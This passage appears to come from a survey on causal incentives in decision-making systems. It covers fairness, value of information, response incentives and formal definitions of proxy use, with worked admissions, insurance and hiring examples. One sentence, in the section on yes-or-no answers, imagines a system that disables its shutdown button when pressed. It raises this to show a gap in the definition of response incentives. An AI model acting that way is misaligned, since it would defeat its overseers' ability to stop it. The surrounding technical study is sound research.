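For instance, suppose each applicant has a noise term u, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. An applicant from group 1 attends the strong school if u is below 0.8, and one from group 2 does if u is below 0.2. If an applicant from group 1 attended the strong school, their u is below 0.8. Had they belonged to group 2, they would have attended only if u were below 0.2, which has probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The predictor outputs "good" for this applicant, but it would have done so with probability only 0.25 had their race been different.

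The 0.25 figure depends on how the noise enters the model. Other functions fit the same attendance rates but give lower figures, down to 0. Attendance data alone can't show which function is right, but none gives more than 0.25, so the policy is unfair under all of them.

Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive. Kusner and colleagues had shown earlier that a decision can be counterfactually unfair only if the attribute directly or indirectly causes it. By that test, the predictor could be unfair with respect to both race and gender, since both have directed paths to the prediction. The newer result shows that rewarding accuracy creates an incentive for unfairness only with respect to race.

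The university could remove this incentive by hiding the high school from the predictor. With the numbers above, that has the following effects:

| | High school observed | High school hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Value of information of race | 0 | 0.12 |
| Response incentive on race | Yes | No |

When the predictor observes the school, race provides no further information about grades, but it still influences the prediction through the school under every optimal policy. When the school is hidden, race has no path to the prediction, so no policy can respond to it. Observing race would now help, however, because it provides some of the information that the school did. Group 1 gets good grades with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and group 2 with probability 0.38, so a predictor that could see race would be right 62% of the time.

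High school is useful to the predictor here because it influences education, and adding the applicant's race would not improve the prediction. The response incentive on race therefore doesn't show that the predictor uses high school as a proxy for race. Carey and colleagues note the related criticism that counterfactual fairness classifies too many decisions as unfair, because it counts a sensitive attribute's influence even when it passes through a variable that may be a reasonable basis for the decision. The diagram doesn't settle whether high school is such a basis, which is an ethical question.

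Value of information can still reveal a risk in the redesigned system. If race has positive value of information, the predictor would use it once it became available, and Everitt and colleagues point out that this can happen through unanticipated correlations with other inputs. For example, if the university later adds home addresses to the application form and race influences where applicants live, the response incentive can return without anybody adding race to the data.

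### Requiring both measures

Carey and colleagues suggest that a system has an incentive for unfairness only if the sensitive attribute has both positive value of information and a response incentive, since either can be present without the other.

A model that estimates car accident risk from a person's address and marital status illustrates the test. Age has value because it affects accident rates, but it affects neither input, so the estimate can't respond to it. Race influences address, and address influences how many accidents get recorded, so race has a response incentive but no value once the model has the address. Marital status has neither. The combined test therefore finds no incentive for unfairness here, although either measure alone would flag one attribute.

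A test that requires both a response incentive and value of information in a particular model would miss a perfect proxy. If the step count always matches activity, activity has a response incentive but no value of information. A lender with an input that perfectly revealed race would also go undetected, even if its objective were to discriminate.

Applying the test to the graph avoids this particular error. The tracker's graph also fits less accurate trackers, for which activity does have positive value. But the graph alone can't show whether the agent infers anything in the specific model being analyzed.

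### When the target comes later

In the tracker example, the target causes the proxy. A barometer is different. Suppose that a farmer checks one in the evening and decides whether to bring in the hay before tomorrow's possible rain. Air pressure influences both the barometer's reading and the rain:

reading ← air pressure → rain

Suppose the pressure is low half the time, the barometer always shows it correctly, and it rains with probability 0.8 after low pressure and 0.2 after high pressure. The farmer earns 1 for bringing in the hay before rain or leaving it out before a dry day, and 0 otherwise. The farmer earns 0.8 on average with the barometer and 0.5 without it, so the reading is worth 0.3. Knowing for certain whether it will rain would be worth a further 0.2.

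The farmer uses the barometer reading as a proxy for rain, but rain has no response incentive. If someone seeded the clouds overnight and made it rain, neither the reading nor the farmer's decision would change. The farmer can respond to the barometer and to air pressure, but no directed path leads from tomorrow's rain to tonight's decision, so no model with this diagram has a response incentive on rain.

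This is normal in forecasting. In the university example, the grade comes after the prediction and doesn't influence it, so even a very accurate predictor can't respond to the grade. Carey and colleagues give a similar example, in which a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer would like to know which students will be ill, since illness affects attendance, but can't know in advance.

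Whether the sprinkler owner's decision responds to changes in the weather depends on the kind of weather report he uses. The post by Everitt and colleagues assumes that the report reflects changes in the weather, so his decision responds to changes in both. That assumption fits a report of current conditions. A forecast of tomorrow's weather works more like the barometer, because the forecast and the weather it predicts have common causes.

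Response incentives, unlike value of information, depend on the direction of the arrows. Everitt and colleagues show this with two diagrams that have the same probabilities under every policy but reverse the arrow between two variables. Besides the agent's observation itself, only the variable that causes it can have a response incentive. The tracker gives the same result if the arrow runs from count to activity because high step counts encourage users to be active. Observing the count is still worth 0.3, and observing activity as well is worth a further 0.2. But now an intervention on activity leaves the recommendation unchanged. Setting the count to high raises the recommendation and usually raises activity too, so it is no longer a mistake for the recommendation to follow the count.

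Therefore, neither the target's value of information nor a response incentive on the target is enough to identify proxy use. The value of information depends on what the proxy doesn't reveal, so it is a poor guide to how much the agent relies on the proxy. An agent can rely on a proxy without having a response incentive on the target, as the farmer does, and it can have a response incentive on the target while using the observation for some other reason, as the grade predictor does with race.

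### What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

A response incentive is either present or absent, however weak the response. A tracker that is right 51% of the time gives activity a response incentive, as does one that is right 99% of the time. With the 51% tracker, switching activity from low to high raises the probability of a high recommendation by only 0.02, and ignoring the count would lower the recommender's expected utility by only 0.01. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results can't compare the strength of incentives.

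The definition of a response incentive doesn't specify how the decision should change. Designers may want an AI system to have an incentive to respond to its shutdown button, but a system that disabled the button whenever someone pressed it would also be responding. In their post, Everitt and colleagues leave it to future work to characterise when an agent will respond appropriately.

The graphical test also requires the analyst to know which variables influence which. In machine learning, designers often know part of this structure because they chose the system's inputs and objective, but they may know much less about how race, schooling and grades influence one another. The 2021 results also cover only a single decision.

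Response incentives describe optimal policies, which a trained system may not follow. If a variable has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy doesn't respond to it, but others may. Suppose the university also admits students from a third school, exactly half of whom get good grades. Either prediction is then equally accurate for those applicants, so an optimal policy could predict good grades for the men and bad grades for the women, even though gender has no response incentive.

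## What it means to use one variable as a proxy for another

Value of information and response incentives each describe a single variable. Researchers who study discrimination and privacy have tried to define proxy use directly, as a relation between a suspected proxy X, the variable Y it stands in for, and a decision D. Y is the user's activity in the tracker example, and is usually a sensitive attribute such as race in discrimination cases.

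Tschantz found that researchers disagree about what this relation is, and he broke their definitions down into elements. These are the ones that matter most for an agent's incentives:

- Capacity: X carries enough information to recreate Y, at least roughly.
- Use: the value of X helps to determine D.
- Target unused: Y itself does not help to determine D.
- Substitution: the model uses X because it does not use Y.
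- Capacity-induced use: the model uses X because X carries information about Y.

Substitution and capacity-induced use are claims about why the model uses X, so an analyst can't establish them by checking capacity and use separately. Tschantz treats all the elements as matters of degree, so the case for calling X a proxy is stronger when more of them hold and when they hold more strongly.

### Proxies as associated variables

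The broadest definition requires only that X have the capacity to stand in for Y, so X is a proxy for Y whenever the two are correlated. Almost any two interesting variables are at least weakly correlated, so this definition makes nearly everything a proxy for race. Tschantz gives the example of a model that uses a genetic test for the sickle hemoglobin allele to predict sickle cell anemia. The allele is associated with race, but calling the test a proxy for race would be odd because the test bears so directly on the disease.

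The correlation also depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool that is sold worldwide but used mostly in Atlanta. X and Y might be strongly correlated in Atlanta and uncorrelated worldwide, and the definition doesn't specify which population to use. The other information available to the model matters too. The language someone speaks at home is much stronger evidence of whether they are an immigrant when combined with the country they live in.

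Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, require the association to run in both directions. X is a perfect proxy for Y only if each determines the other. They chose this because a model with enough inputs can predict almost any attribute from all of them together, so a one-way requirement would condemn most machine-learned models. For imperfect proxies, they measure the strength of the association by

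d(X, Y) = 1 − [H(X | Y) + H(Y | X)] / H(X, Y)

Here H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair, which is the uncertainty, in bits, about both variables, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for independent variables.

A variable that reveals Y with certainty can score lower on this measure than one that is often wrong. Tschantz considers a gym with separate locker rooms for men and women, where a locker number reveals the user's sex but sex doesn't reveal the locker number. If each room has 64 equally popular lockers, the locker number scores 1/7, or about 0.14. The fitness tracker's step count, which is wrong about activity one time in five, scores 0.16. Datta and his co-authors told Tschantz that they would describe the locker number as something from which a program can compute a proxy, namely the room.

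### What happens inside the program

That answer explains the other half of their definition, which looks for proxies among a program's intermediate computations as well as its inputs. They split a program into a part p₁, which computes an intermediate value X from the inputs, and a part p₂, which combines X with the inputs to produce D. The influence of X is the probability that D changes when X takes the value it would have for another randomly chosen person, with everything else held fixed:

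ι = Pr[p₂(v, p₁(v)) ≠ p₂(v, p₁(v′))]

where v and v′ are the inputs for two people drawn independently. A program has (ε, δ)-proxy use of Y if some intermediate value has an association with Y of at least ε and an influence greater than δ. Datta and colleagues leave it to human experts to judge whether a particular proxy use is inappropriate.

In their examples, a retailer can infer from purchases whether a customer is pregnant. If it advertises baby products to the customers it infers are pregnant, it uses the purchases as a proxy for pregnancy. If it selects customers by a mix of purchases unrelated to pregnancy, it isn't using them as a proxy for pregnancy, even though it could have drawn the inference from the same data.

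The retailer could also disguise its proxy use by advertising to some people who aren't pregnant and ignore advertisements anyway. Suppose that half of all customers are pregnant and that half of each group looks at advertisements. The retailer sends baby advertisements to pregnant customers who look and to customers who aren't pregnant and don't look. Half of each group then receives them, so anyone who examined only the outcomes would find no connection with pregnancy. But the program contains an intermediate value that has an association of 1 with pregnancy and an influence of 0.5.

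Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on the function a program computes can have four properties they consider natural:

- A model has proxy use of Y if Y is an input that influences its output.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it, computed from the other inputs, does not end proxy use.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are independent of Y has no proxy use of Y.

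A small case shows the conflict. Suppose purchases h always match pregnancy y, and a model outputs 1 if h and y differ and 0 otherwise. Pregnancy influences the output, so the model has proxy use of pregnancy. If we replace y with its prediction from purchases, which is h, the new model compares h with itself and always outputs 0. The property about replacing inputs says this model should still have proxy use. But its output doesn't depend on its inputs, so it is equivalent to a model with no inputs, which can't have proxy use of anything.

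Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by applying their definition to the text of the program. A program that infers pregnancy and then cancels out the inference has proxy use, while one that simply outputs 0 does not. So two programs can behave identically on every input even though only one has proxy use.

### A causal path through the proxy

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, start from a causal graph of the world instead of the program. They define a proxy as any descendant of the sensitive attribute in that graph that the analyst chooses to label as one. The label is meant for observable features, such as a name, that are clearly correlated with the attribute and should not affect the decision. One reason to use proxies is that it is hard to say what intervening on someone's race would mean, whereas changing the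 name on an application is easy.

They distinguish potential proxy discrimination, which requires only a directed path from the attribute to the decision that passes through the proxy, from proxy discrimination proper. A predictor is free of proxy discrimination if

P(D | do(X = x)) = P(D | do(X = x′))

for every pair of values x and x′. The path can exist without the discrimination, because effects along different paths can cancel out.

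For instance, suppose that interviewers add half a point to an applicant's score for each point of name familiarity, and that a hiring model gives the interview score a weight of 2. Each point of familiarity then raises the model's output by 1, even if the name is hidden from the model. Kilbertus and colleagues show that one can remove this effect by letting the model see the name and giving its familiarity a weight, here −1, that cancels the indirect effect.

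The corrected model has no proxy discrimination by this causal definition, because changing the name no longer changes the output when the interview score is allowed to change in response. If names are strongly associated with ethnicity, the model does have proxy use by the definition of Datta and colleagues, because changing the name while holding the interview score fixed changes the output. The causal definition seems better suited to the purpose here, since the model uses the name only to undo the interviewers' bias.

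Requiring a proxy to be a descendant of Y also rules out some ordinary proxies. In Tschantz's example, an employer who wants to avoid workers with high healthcare costs asks applicants to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both willingness to gather carts and low healthcare costs, but neither causes the other. Similarly, air pressure affects both the farmer's barometer and tomorrow's rain.

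Neither definition covers why a system uses the variable. The calorie recommender and the badly designed system rewarded for matching the step count have the same association (0.16) and the same influence (0.5), and they respond in the same way to interventions on the count.

These definitions can also apply when Y is available. In a companion paper, *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta and his co-authors acknowledge that statisticians usually reserve "proxy" for something that stands in for a hard-to-observe variable, but they drop this condition. Tschantz agrees that a model can use Y directly and also use X because X is correlated with Y.

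### Use because of the association

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact, the legal concept in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms a protected group. Under their definition, such a practice is proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the discriminator at least partly because of that disproportionate effect.

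Prince and Schwarcz's main example is a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns to make genetic testing for BRCA variants, which greatly raise the risk of some cancers, more available to African Americans. Membership is associated with both genetic risk and race, and the higher price falls disproportionately on people at genetic risk and on African Americans. They argue that the model uses membership as a proxy for genetic risk but probably not for race.

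The test is to control for each variable in turn. If the model controls for genetic risk, membership should no longer help to predict claims, which means that genetic risk screens off membership from claims. If the model controls for race instead, membership should be as useful as before, provided that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy. The same test gives the intuitive answer for sickle cell anemia, since the allele still predicts the disease in a model that controls for race.

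Proxy discrimination can be unintentional. Many banks that refused to serve mainly Black neighborhoods, a practice known as redlining, did so to exclude Black customers without mentioning race. The life insurer, by contrast, may want only to predict claims and may not know why the Facebook group is predictive. Both cases meet the definition because the association with the protected group makes the practice useful.

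Tschantz classifies this definition as capacity-induced use and distinguishes it from substitution with two examples. In one, X and Y each predict the outcome but are unrelated to each other. Either is enough for the model to reach the required accuracy, but X costs more, so the model uses Y if that is allowed and X if not. This is substitution but not capacity-induced use, because X carries no information about Y.

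In his other example, the model uses X because X is correlated with Y and Y is correlated with the outcome. But the learning algorithm uses every permitted feature correlated with the outcome, as some forms of regression do, so the model would use X whether or not it had Y. Its use of X is therefore capacity-induced, but X is not a substitute for Y.

The definitions compare as follows:

| Definition of a proxy | What connects X with Y | Must X affect the decision? | Must the connection explain the use? |
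|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Any correlation | No | No |
| Causal path through a proxy | X is a descendant of Y that the analyst labels a proxy | Yes | No |
| (ε, δ)-proxy use | Association of at least ε, in both directions | Yes, by more than δ | No |
| Use caused by the association | X predicts Y | Yes | Yes |

### The same admissions policy for two reasons

The two universities in the Berkeley admissions example show why the reason for using a variable matters. One is filling places, and the other is skewing its student body by gender. Judea Pearl argued that Berkeley had not discriminated, since gender affected admission only through the applicant's choice of department. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues point out that his argument assumes Berkeley was filling places.

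The paper presents the two universities as diagrams without numbers. Suppose half the applicants are women, women apply to a competitive department with probability 0.8 and men with probability 0.2, and everyone else applies to a less competitive one. This version leaves out student performance, which both universities also care about. The place-filling university gains 1 by admitting someone to the less competitive department, which has room, and loses 1 by admitting someone to the competitive one, which is full. The skewing university gains 1 by admitting a man and loses 1 by admitting a woman. Rejecting an applicant is worth 0 to both.

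If the two universities observe only an applicant's department, both should admit everyone who applies to the less competitive department and nobody else. They then admit 80% of the men and 20% of the women. At both universities, department choice has the same association with gender (0.16) and the same influence on admission (0.5), and changing an applicant's department changes the decision in the same way.

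In Kilbertus and colleagues' approach, the analyst decides whether department choice is a proxy or a "resolving variable", a variable that the sensitive attribute influences in an acceptable way. An analyst who knew the two universities' aims could label department choice differently for each, but nothing in their shared causal graph would justify doing so.

The two universities differ in what they would do with more information:

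| The university observes | Place-filling university | Skewing university |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| department | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| gender | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Once the universities know an applicant's department, only the skewing university gains from also learning the applicant's gender, and it gains 0.2. If they learned the gender first, the place-filling university would still want to know the department, but the skewing university would not. So only the skewing university has a reason to infer gender from department choice.

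### A test for substitution

This difference suggests a way to apply Tschantz's idea of substitution to influence diagrams. Tschantz left a mathematical definition to future work. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a 2023 post by the Causal Incentives Working Group, describes a formal understanding of proxies as an important open question. The test below is a reconstruction from published definitions, not a published theorem.

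Let Z be the agent's other observations, and let V(Z) be the best expected utility it can attain by observing them. Neither X nor Y may be downstream of the decision. The agent has an incentive to use X as a substitute for Y if

V(Z, X) > V(Z) and V(Z, X, Y) = V(Z, Y)

That is, X is material while Y is hidden, but becomes immaterial once the agent observes Y. When X is material, every optimal policy depends on it, because a policy that ignored X could do no better than V(Z). When X is immaterial, at least one optimal policy ignores it. So the agent needs X to do as well as it can only when it can't observe Y.

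The test gives the following results for examples from earlier sections, where the agent has no other observations:

| X as a proxy for Y | Neither | X only | Y only | Both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step count for activity | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| Step count for activity, with reward for matching the count | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Fails |
| Barometer for rain | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
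| High school for race, in predicting grades | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.7 | Fails |
| Department for gender, place-filling university | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Fails |
| Department for gender, skewing university | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Passes |

High school fails as a proxy for race because the grade predictor isn't using it just to infer race. It adds 0.08 to the predictor's accuracy even when the predictor is given the applicant's race. Race would pass as a proxy for high school if the predictor could observe race but not the school. In the badly designed recommender, the count fails as a proxy for activity because the recommender's objective is the count itself. Response incentives couldn't distinguish this recommender from one whose objective is activity.

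The barometer passes this test even though rain has no response incentive. A perfectly accurate step count also passes, although it did not qualify under the proposal to require both value of information and a response incentive. Observing the step count is worth 0.5 if the agent does not observe activity, and nothing if it does.

Another version requires only the diagram. Suppose X is a requisite observation but becomes nonrequisite when we add an information link from Y to the decision. Everitt and colleagues' 2021 criterion then guarantees that X is immaterial once the agent observes Y, whatever the probabilities. But a requisite observation can still be worthless, so the diagram can show only where an agent could have an incentive to substitute X for Y.

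### When immateriality isn't enough

The numerical test can count X as a proxy for a variable that the agent has no reason to infer. The dirty gym clothes from the earlier example have a value of 0.2 to a recommender that sees only them, and 0 to one that sees the step count. The test therefore counts the clothes as a proxy for the step count. But the recommender's goal doesn't depend on the count, and the recommender has no reason to infer it. The clothes and the count are both evidence about activity, and the clothes are the weaker evidence.

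Suppose an agent wants to open a safe that accepts either of two codes, which someone chose independently at random. Knowing one code is very useful to the agent if it doesn't know the other, and useless if it does. Each code therefore passes as a proxy for the other, even though neither reveals anything about the other. This is a variant of Tschantz's example of substitution without capacity.

Both problems disappear if Y must screen off X, meaning that once the agent knows Y and its other observations, X provides no further information about the utility of any decision. This is a stronger condition than X being immaterial. The clothes then fail as a proxy for the count because they still change the probability that the user was active. Each code fails because it still determines whether entering it would open the safe. The version of the test that uses only the diagram already excludes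 both cases, since X remains requisite after the agent observes Y.

The stronger condition also ensures that X is useful because of what it reveals about Y. If Y screens off X, the expected utility of a decision d is

E[U | d, x, z] = Σ_y P(y | x, z) · E[U | d, y, z]

X appears in the formula only through P(y | x, z), the agent's belief about Y. If X provided no information about Y, it would drop out and have no value. So when X is material and Y screens it off, both substitution and capacity-induced use hold, at least for an optimal agent.

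One could instead try to define capacity-induced use directly, by breaking the association between X and Y and checking whether X loses its value. Tschantz warns that there is no obvious standard way to break it, and the result can depend on the method. In the gym clothes example, dirtying the clothes at random breaks their association with the step count and makes them useless. Randomizing the step count also breaks the association, but the clothes remain as useful as before.

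### Cases the stronger test still gets wrong

A variable can be both evidence about Y and relevant in its own right. Suppose that the recommender also files a claim for an insurance discount and gains 0.2 if the claim matches the recorded step count. This gives:

| The recommender observes | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6 |
| step count | 1 |
| activity | 1.16 |
| both | 1.2 |

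The count is worth 0.4 when activity is hidden and still worth 0.04 when activity is visible, so it fails the test. But 0.3 of the 0.4 comes from improving the calorie recommendation, which the count can do only as a proxy for activity. Prince and Schwarcz would call this proxy use, because their definition requires only that the usefulness come partly from the association.

Prince and Schwarcz discuss a real case that may be like this, in which auto and home insurers use credit information to set premiums. Credit information could predict claims because people with low incomes file claims for smaller losses, or because it measures how careful people are. They think much of the evidence supports the second explanation. If both were true, controlling for income would reduce but not eliminate the predictive power of credit information.

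The change in X's value when the agent observes Y isn't a reliable measure of how much of X's usefulness comes from Y. In the discount example, observing activity lowers the count's value by 0.36, which is more than the 0.3 that the count contributes as evidence about activity. The extra drop occurs because activity also helps the recommender guess the count and file the right claim. Observing Y can also make X more valuable. A step count from a tracker that may be reporting activity in reverse is worth nothing until the agent learns the state of the firmware, and then it is worth 0.5.

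In statistics, the corresponding approach is to compare the weight a model gives X with and without Y as an input. Suppose expected claims rise by 1 for each unit of X and by 2 for each unit of Y, and Y is on average 0.5 higher for each additional unit of X. A linear model without Y gives X a weight of 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2. Adding Y reduces the weight to 1, so half of the original weight came from X's association with Y. Tschantz traces the use of this method for proxies to a report by the US Federal Trade Commission. The method gives a clear answer here because the effects of X and Y are additive, which is often not true in a decision problem.

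Redundant proxies cause the opposite error. When the wrist and phone displays always agree, neither is material, so neither passes the test, even though the recommender relies on the count. Testing the displays as a pair corrects this, because together they are worth 0.3 when activity is hidden and nothing when it is known.

But if an analyst can test any set of observations, the set containing the step count and the color of the user's shoes also passes. The analyst therefore needs the sets that pass and contain no smaller set that passes. The pair of displays qualifies, because neither display passes when the agent has the other. The step count and shoe color do not, because the step count passes alone. With 20 observations, there are more than a million sets to check. Prince and Schwarcz argue that a learning system with enough data will find less obvious proxies when someone removes the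 obvious ones, which suggests that redundancy is common in the systems where proxy use is a concern.

Finally, the test cannot distinguish between two candidates for Y that carry the same information. Suppose that every woman who applies to the skewing university attended a girls' school and every man attended a boys' school. Department choice then passes the test as a proxy for both gender and school type, though the university cares only about gender. Regression has the same problem. Tschantz describes two identical features, each of which gets a weight of 1 when it is the only input and 0.5 when both are available. An auditor who started with either feature would conclude that it was a proxy for the other.

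The diagram does contain the missing information, because its arrow into utility comes from gender and not from the type of school. Requiring Y to have a direct arrow into utility would therefore select gender, and it would select rain over air pressure as what the farmer uses the barometer to predict. But it would rule out some reasonable descriptions, such as using the app's distance estimate as a proxy for the step count on the way to inferring activity. It would also make the result depend on how the analyst drew the utility node. An outsider who has only past decisions about applicants whose gender and type of school always matched can't tell from them which of the two the university cared about.

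## When optimal use of a proxy brings in unwanted information

The skewing university used department choice as a proxy because it wanted to act on gender. But a predictor can treat men and women very differently even when its designer rewards only accuracy, the outcomes it learns from are correct, and nothing changes between training and use. A feature that is good evidence about the target usually carries other information too, and the predictor can't always use the evidence without also using that information.

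Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, work out when this happens. They treat the prediction as a decision in an influence diagram, with accuracy as the utility, so they can reuse the results on requisite observations.

### Comparing predictions with labels

Let Y be the label, meaning the true outcome the predictor learns to predict, and let Ŷ be the prediction. Let A be a sensitive attribute that takes the value a₀ for one group and a₁ for another. Introduced total variation is the gap between the groups' average predictions minus the gap between their average labels:

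ITV = |E(Ŷ | a₁) − E(Ŷ | a₀)| − |E(Y | a₁) − E(Y | a₀)|

If ITV is positive, the predictor has added to the disparity in the labels. A predictor that is always right has an ITV of zero, because its predictions match the labels. So the problem can only arise when the features don't fully determine the outcome.

In Ashurst and colleagues' main example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a hiring test using only their degree subject, which is either maths or statistics. Of the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and the proportions are reversed for the women. Among maths graduates, 51% pass the test, compared with 49% of statistics graduates. The best predictor depends on whether the designer scores it by squared error or by zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

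| | Squared error | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for maths | 0.51 | 1 |
| Prediction for statistics | 0.49 | 0 |
| Average prediction for men | 0.506 | 0.8 |
| Average prediction for women | 0.494 | 0.2 |
| Disparity in predictions | 0.012 | 0.6 |
| Disparity in labels | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Introduced total variation | 0 | 0.588 |

Under zero-one loss, the predictor turns a gap of about one percentage point into a gap of 60 points. If half the applicants are women, using the degree raises its accuracy only from 0.5 to 0.51.

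The predictor has no incentive to infer gender here. Given the degree, gender adds no information about the test. The degree also fails the substitution test as a proxy for gender, because it improves accuracy from 0.506 to 0.51 even when the applicant's gender is already an input. The disparity is a by-product of using the degree to predict the test. The same effect occurred on a smaller scale when the university predicted grades from high schools. The labels differed by 0.24 between the racial groups and the predictions by 0.6, an introduced variation of 0.36.

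### Why the loss function matters

As in the gym clothes example, the best choice between two options changes only when the probability crosses one half. Under zero-one loss, two groups whose probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half therefore get predictions of 0 and 1, however small the difference between them. Under squared error, the best prediction is the expected label given the features. Ashurst and colleagues call any loss function with this property P-admissible, a term from a 1993 paper on loss functions. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is P-admissible too.

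For an arbitrary loss function, they prove that a diagram allows an incentive for introduced variation if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. Allowing the incentive means that, in some model with that diagram, every optimal predictor has a positive ITV. The "only if" direction holds because some optimal predictor uses only the requisite features. If none of those is associated with the attribute, its average prediction is the same for both groups, so it cannot have added a disparity. A common cause of the attribute and the feature is enough to meet the condition, even if the attribute doesn't cause the feature.

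For the other direction they construct models, one of which shows a different way zero-one loss can go wrong. Suppose the label is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4 in both groups. The only feature records the label perfectly for one group and is blank for the other. The predictor gets everyone in the recorded group right, so their average prediction is 0.2, the same as their average label. For the blank group it does best by always guessing the more common label, +1, so their average prediction is 1. The average predictions therefore differ by 0.8, even though the labels have the same distribution in both groups. Under squared error the predictor would predict 0.2 for everyone in the blank group, and the disparity would disappear.

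### A test that is biased against one group

Squared error doesn't always prevent the problem. In another of Ashurst and colleagues' examples, adapted from work by Chiappa and Isaac, a model predicts whether music students will pass the final test of a course. Its only input is their result on an initial test, a proxy for musical aptitude. Half the students are women, and half of each gender have high aptitude. High-aptitude students pass the final test with probability 0.95 and low-aptitude students with probability 0.05, whatever their gender, so the labels show no gender disparity.

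The initial test is biased. All high-aptitude men pass it, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Students with low aptitude pass it 5% of the time. A fail therefore means something different for each gender. A man who fails certainly has low aptitude, while a woman who fails has high aptitude with probability 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 0.095. The best predictions under squared error are:

| Initial test | Gender | Gender hidden | Gender supplied |
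|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Man | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Fail | Woman | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Pass | Man | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Pass | Woman | 0.905 | 0.903 |

Ashurst and colleagues list 0.01 in their published table for men who fail when gender is supplied. But their stated probabilities give 0.05, and only 0.05 produces the equal group averages they report.

With gender hidden, the average prediction is 0.520 for men and 0.480 for women, because men pass the initial test more often (52.5% against 47.5%). The labels have no disparity, so the introduced variation is 0.04, or 0.05 under zero-one loss.

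Unlike the hiring model, this predictor has an incentive to infer gender, since gender would help it interpret the initial test. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, under a P-admissible loss, a diagram can allow an incentive for introduced variation only if it meets the earlier condition and the attribute is not among the features but is d-connected to the utility given those features. The added requirement is the graphical condition for the attribute to have value of information, as gender does here.

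The proof takes three steps. The predictor reports the expected label given its features. If the attribute adds nothing to those features, that equals the expected label given the features and the attribute. Averaging within each group then gives

E(Ŷ | a) = E[E(Y | features) | a] = E[E(Y | features, a) | a] = E(Y | a)

so the groups' average predictions match their average labels. In the hiring example the degree screens off gender and the middle step holds. It fails in the music example because the features leave out something that gender would reveal.

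However, that value is a poor guide to the size of the disparity. With the numbers above, knowing gender would lower the expected squared error by less than 0.001, from 0.0860 to 0.0851, while hiding it produces a gap of 0.04.

### Supplying the sensitive attribute

Giving the predictor the sensitive attribute therefore removes the incentive for introduced variation under any P-admissible loss. In the music example, predictions then average exactly 0.5 for both genders. This goes against "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a model is fair if it isn't given the attribute. Linear least-squares predictors were already known to remove this kind of bias when all the relationships are linear, and the theorem extends this result to nonlinear relationships.

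Women who passed the initial test lose slightly from this, getting 0.903 instead of 0.905, because a pass is slightly weaker evidence of aptitude for a woman than for a man. Women who failed gain more than these women lose. Still, Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that high-aptitude women who passed may think it unfair that the model lowers their score because of their gender.

Breaking the averages down by aptitude shows a further limit:

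| Average prediction for | Gender hidden | Gender supplied |
|---|---|---|
| High-aptitude men | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| High-aptitude women | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Low-aptitude men | 0.136 | 0.093 |
| Low-aptitude women | 0.136 | 0.174 |

Giving the predictor gender barely helps the high-aptitude women whom the biased test harmed. Their predictions remain about 0.08 below those of equally able men. The group averages become equal because low-aptitude women now get higher predictions than low-aptitude men. No predictor using these features can do much better, because it would take a better test to show which of the women who failed are talented.

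A stricter standard called separation requires the prediction to be independent of the attribute once the label is known. Ashurst and colleagues show that if the label is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies between them, separation rules out a positive ITV. The reverse doesn't hold, and the music predictor with gender supplied is an example. They also define a measure based on mutual information, written I, and prove that

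I(Ŷ; A) − I(Y; A) = I(Ŷ; A | Y) − I(Y; A | Ŷ)

The left-hand side is the information about the attribute that the predictions contain beyond what the labels contain. The right-hand side consists of the amounts by which the predictor violates separation and sufficiency. Sufficiency requires the label to be independent of the attribute once the prediction is known. By this measure, supplying gender makes the music predictor much worse. The predictions reveal only about 0.002 bits about gender when it is hidden, but supplying it makes all four predictions different, so each one identifies the student's gender exactly, which is a full bit. Mutual information counts any dependence, even a difference of 0.004 between two predictions, whereas ITV counts only the difference in averages. A designer therefore has to decide which of these matters before calling the attribute a remedy.

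The remedy also depends on not rounding the predictions. If the school admits everyone whose prediction is above one half, it admits those who passed the initial test whether or not the model knows their gender, and the gap stays at 0.05. Ashurst and colleagues point out that admitting each student with probability equal to the prediction would preserve the result, though this can reduce accuracy. For the music students, thresholding gives the right answer in 90.5% of cases, while randomising would give it in only 83%. An output that is already a quantity, such as an insurance payment, needs neither thresholding nor randomising.

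A real case from medicine resembles the music test. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted colorectal cancer over ten years for 77,836 adults, most of them recruited at community health centers in the southeastern United States. Family history is a known risk factor, but Black participants more often said they didn't know theirs. A recorded family history raised the odds of cancer by a factor of 1.74 among White participants and had no detectable effect among Black participants.

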